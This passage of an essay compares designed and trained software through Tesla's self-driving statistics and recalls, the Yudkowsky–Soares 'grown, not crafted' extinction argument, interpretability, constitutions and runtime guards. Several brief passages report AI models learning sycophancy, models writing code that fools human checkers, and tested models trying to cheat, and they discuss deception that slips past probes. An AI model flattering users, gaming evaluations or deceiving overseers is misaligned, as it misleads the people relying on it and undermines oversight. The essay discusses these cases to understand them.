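Each of the seven conditions either holds or doesn't, so there are 128 combinations, and the rule lets the car roll in only one of them. An engineer could check all 128 in an afternoon and prove that, if the code matches the rule, the function never takes a car through a junction faster than 5.6 miles an hour.

The proof covers only what the car detects. The car can still fail to detect a pedestrian who is there, and checking the rule can't prevent that. Proof is also much rarer in ordinary software than this small example suggests, and it's unlikely that anyone proved much about the 300,000 lines of version 11.

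A network that drives from eight cameras has far too many possible inputs to check them all, so its developers rely on tests. In its European filing, Tesla reports more than 230,000 tests of single encounters, such as a roundabout or a pedestrian crossing, with no safety-critical events. When an event doesn't happen in n independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). Tesla's result is therefore compatible with a rate of about one critical event in every 77,000 encounters, and this limit applies only to encounters like those tested.

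Tesla also reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road, than when people drive Teslas themselves with the usual active safety features on. Tesla says the figures are observational and that it couldn't control for weather, time of day or traffic. These factors matter because drivers choose when to switch FSD on.

Suppose Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) makes no difference to safety, and every car has 1 collision per million miles in easy conditions and 4 in hard ones. If 90 per cent of FSD miles are in easy conditions, cars using it will have 1.3 collisions per million miles. If people split their own driving evenly between easy and hard conditions, they will have 2.5. FSD would then appear to cut collisions by 48 per cent. Nobody outside Tesla can say how much of the difference in Tesla's real figures comes from where and when people use FSD. Those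 figures also describe a car with a person ready to take over, so they don't measure the network alone.

Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA in June, citing a Reuters investigation, that Tesla appeared to have used "misleading and incomplete safety statistics". The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla’s self-driving AI won’t ride in it* (2026) reports that seven of the nine former labellers Reuters interviewed would not ride in a Tesla using FSD. Their job was to help correct the system's mistakes, which may have given them a gloomier view than the average journey would justify. But such disputes are hard to avoid when the case for a system's safety consists of statistics its maker collected.

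### Where a fault came from

Tesla could trace the rolling stop to firmware release 2020.40.4.10 of 20 October 2020, and could list the affected cars from its release records.

The red-light investigation has been harder. NHTSA found that several incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and understood that Tesla had since taken action there. A local fix like this can work without anyone learning why the car went wrong or whether it will do the same elsewhere. By December 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports. It asked Tesla for 33 pieces of information about each complaint or report the company knew of, including the software and map versions. It also asked for every potentially relevant change to the system and the reason for each.

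Speeding shows why a record of the car's behaviour often isn't enough. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, Sinkewicz (2026) reports that a Belgian group tested FSD around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most of the 30 kilometre-an-hour zones. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* gives the figure as 55 per cent of cases, with an average speed of 44 kilometres an hour.

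Copying drivers who speed would explain this, but so would several other causes, and an observer outside the car can't tell which is responsible. In 90 per cent of those zones, the car's screen showed a limit of 50, sometimes just after the system had correctly read a sign for 30. Tesla also wants its cars to exceed the limit when the surrounding traffic does, so some of the speeding may be deliberate. The former labellers told Reuters that engineers and managers treated speeding as a low priority, which could explain why it persisted, whatever its original cause.

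Developers can look for the source of a learned fault by experiment, as Betley and colleagues did when they varied the users' reasons for wanting insecure code. These experiments can be very informative, but each requires another training run, and outsiders also need the data and an early version of the model. Subliminal learning is harder to investigate, because someone who read every training example might still not find the cause.

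### "Grown, not crafted"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build a much larger argument on the difference between training and design. They say that developers grow AI systems and do not craft them, and that this will give the systems drives nobody intended. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the online supplement to their book, sets out the reasoning:

1. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves measured behaviour, and it tends to find the easiest mechanism first.
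2. A simple drive is usually easier to find than an understanding of the purpose behind it. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, without any plan for surviving the winter.
3. The drive and the purpose lead to similar behaviour during training, so training can't tell them apart. A taste for sugar once led people to nutritious food.
4. New abilities and options separate them. People invented junk food, which satisfies the taste better than anything nutritious does.
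5. A very capable AI system would therefore pursue strange aims left over from its training. Human extinction could follow as a side effect, so developers should stop trying to build one.

Their main example from current systems is flattery. The training data fit "help the user" and "get the user's approval" equally well, and they argue that models have learned something closer to the second. The studies of sycophancy give this some support, as does the car that learned to brake when its brake light was on. In both cases, the system learned something that was correlated with the right behaviour but could differ from it.

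The argument is weaker when it moves from "nobody designed this" to "nobody can control this". Trott examines the metaphor of engineers as gardeners, who choose the soil, seeds and water but don't direct the growth itself. Engineers likewise choose the data and the objective but not the mechanisms that form. Trott thinks the metaphor conveys this well but has mixed feelings about it, because it leaves unclear what people fail to understand and why. More precisely, engineers know what they trained a model to do, but often don't know why or how it also does other things.

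That is a gap in understanding, but people control many things they don't fully understand. Trott gives anaesthesia as an example of something poorly understood, yet anaesthetists can put patients to sleep and wake them up because they have long experience of which doses do what. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee control over it. Tesla's engineers had written the rules for the cars it recalled in February 2023, and the cars still drove incorrectly at junctions.

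Yudkowsky and Soares also compare developers to natural selection, which leaves out much of what developers do. Unlike natural selection, OpenAI chose a list of traits in advance and compared two versions of a model on 53 tests, and it got some of what it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the tests don't distinguish an honest model from one that behaves in ways that graders of honesty like. The improvements in unrelated fields make a narrow trick less likely, but they don't show whether the model has learned to be honest or to please graders.

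The argument needs a further premise, because control without understanding depends on experience, and experience is a guide only to similar cases. An anaesthetist's knowledge of doses would be little use with a new species. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a system far more capable than people would be such a case, and that developers wouldn't get a second attempt. If they are right, the lack of a design is a very serious loss. If capabilities grow gradually enough for developers to find and correct each problem as it appears, it is a more ordinary engineering risk. The examples of the squirrel and the sugar illustrate how unintended drives can arise, but they don't help much to decide between these possibilities.

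### What training offers in return

Designed software has these five properties only for tasks that somebody can program. In Isaacson's chapter, the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff showed Musk a road strewn with bins, fallen traffic cones and other debris. The learned planner steered around them, crossing lane lines where it had to. A programmer could write a rule for a fallen cone, but there is no obvious limit to how many such rules would be needed. A million examples of what people do can contain a great deal that nobody has managed to write down. The team found that the network drove poorly until it had learned from about a million clips, and became really good after a million and a half.

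Nobody designed human drivers either. They can't state most of their own rules, and nobody has proved how they will behave in every situation. Society lets them drive after a short test and corrects them with fines. By that standard, a trained policy with billions of miles of driving behind it has been examined extensively.

The comparison with a human driving test has limits. An examiner knows what people are like, and so can assume things the test doesn't check, such as that a new driver wants to stay alive. Human drivers also make their mistakes separately. When a company installs one policy in a million cars, a fault in handling a particular kind of junction appears in all of them on the same day, although one good correction can also fix them all.

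### Getting some of the design back

Developers have four main ways to recover part of what training gives up.

Interpretability researchers try to recover the reasons for a trained model's behaviour. Trott's example is the induction circuit, which researchers have found in many language models. It looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts the word that followed it, so once "Mrs Okafor" has appeared, the circuit predicts "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". Trott cautions that researchers look for circuits only after training and generally can't be certain that they have identified a circuit's function correctly.

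By 2026, researchers could trace some short computations in a commercial model, and Goodfire had used an internal signal to train a smaller model not to cheat. But tracing works on only a minority of prompts, and probes can miss deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model. So far, interpretability is more useful to engineers for investigating a suspected fault than for showing that a system has none.

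A written constitution restores the explicit specification that training on behaviour leaves out. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document that sets out the values they should follow and the reasons for them. The Decoder contrasts this with OpenAI's method of choosing measurable traits and rewarding them. Anthropic says its approach makes the models more resistant to attacks, but nobody has yet compared the two methods directly.

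People can read a constitution, criticise it and hold the company to it, which they can't do with a set of parameters. But a constitution only influences training, whereas Tesla's seven conditions controlled the car directly. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models from both companies, all of them tried to cheat. A developer therefore still has to test whether a model follows its constitution.

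Formal guarantees can cover a programmed guard placed around the learned policy. In the junction example, a car travelling at 14 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 14²/12, or 16.3 metres, to stop. Ten times a second, the guard calculates where the policy's next action would leave the car. It allows the action if the car could still stop before the line at the red light, and otherwise brakes fully. At 20 metres from the line, holding a steady speed for a tenth of a second leaves 18.6 metres, so the guard allows it. At 17 metres, it would leave only 15.6, so the guard brakes.

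If the car can stop now, it will still be able to stop after full braking or any action the guard allows, so it never crosses the line on red. This proof covers every input to the policy and holds even if the policy is terrible, because it uses no facts about the network.

The proof depends on facts about the road. If rain halves the braking, the car needs 32.7 metres to stop and the guard acts too late. The guard also has to detect that the light is red. In Musk's 2023 drive, the car had identified the wrong light, so a guard using the same detection would not have stopped it. In the Belgian zones, a guard that enforced the limit on the screen would usually have permitted 50, and the average speed was 44.

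Some proofs concern the network itself. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units and took in a few measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Driving networks are much larger and work from images, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "there is a cyclist in this picture" that a proof could use.

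Finally, a learned system can write ordinary code. A language model could study the recordings and write a program like the rule with 2.5 in it, instead of driving the car itself. Engineers could then read the program, change one line and perhaps prove something about it, even if they didn't understand the model that wrote it. If the program rolled through stop signs as the recorded drivers did, engineers could find the code responsible. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* takes a similar approach in psychology, using AI agents to produce explicit theories that people can examine.

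The benefit depends on people being able to check the programs they get. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training had made the programs that fooled students harder to read. A model can also produce code much faster than anyone can review it, which would recreate the problem of the 300,000 lines. Some abilities, such as recognising objects in pictures, don't seem to fit into readable code at all, so a program that has to find the cyclists would still need to call a learned network.
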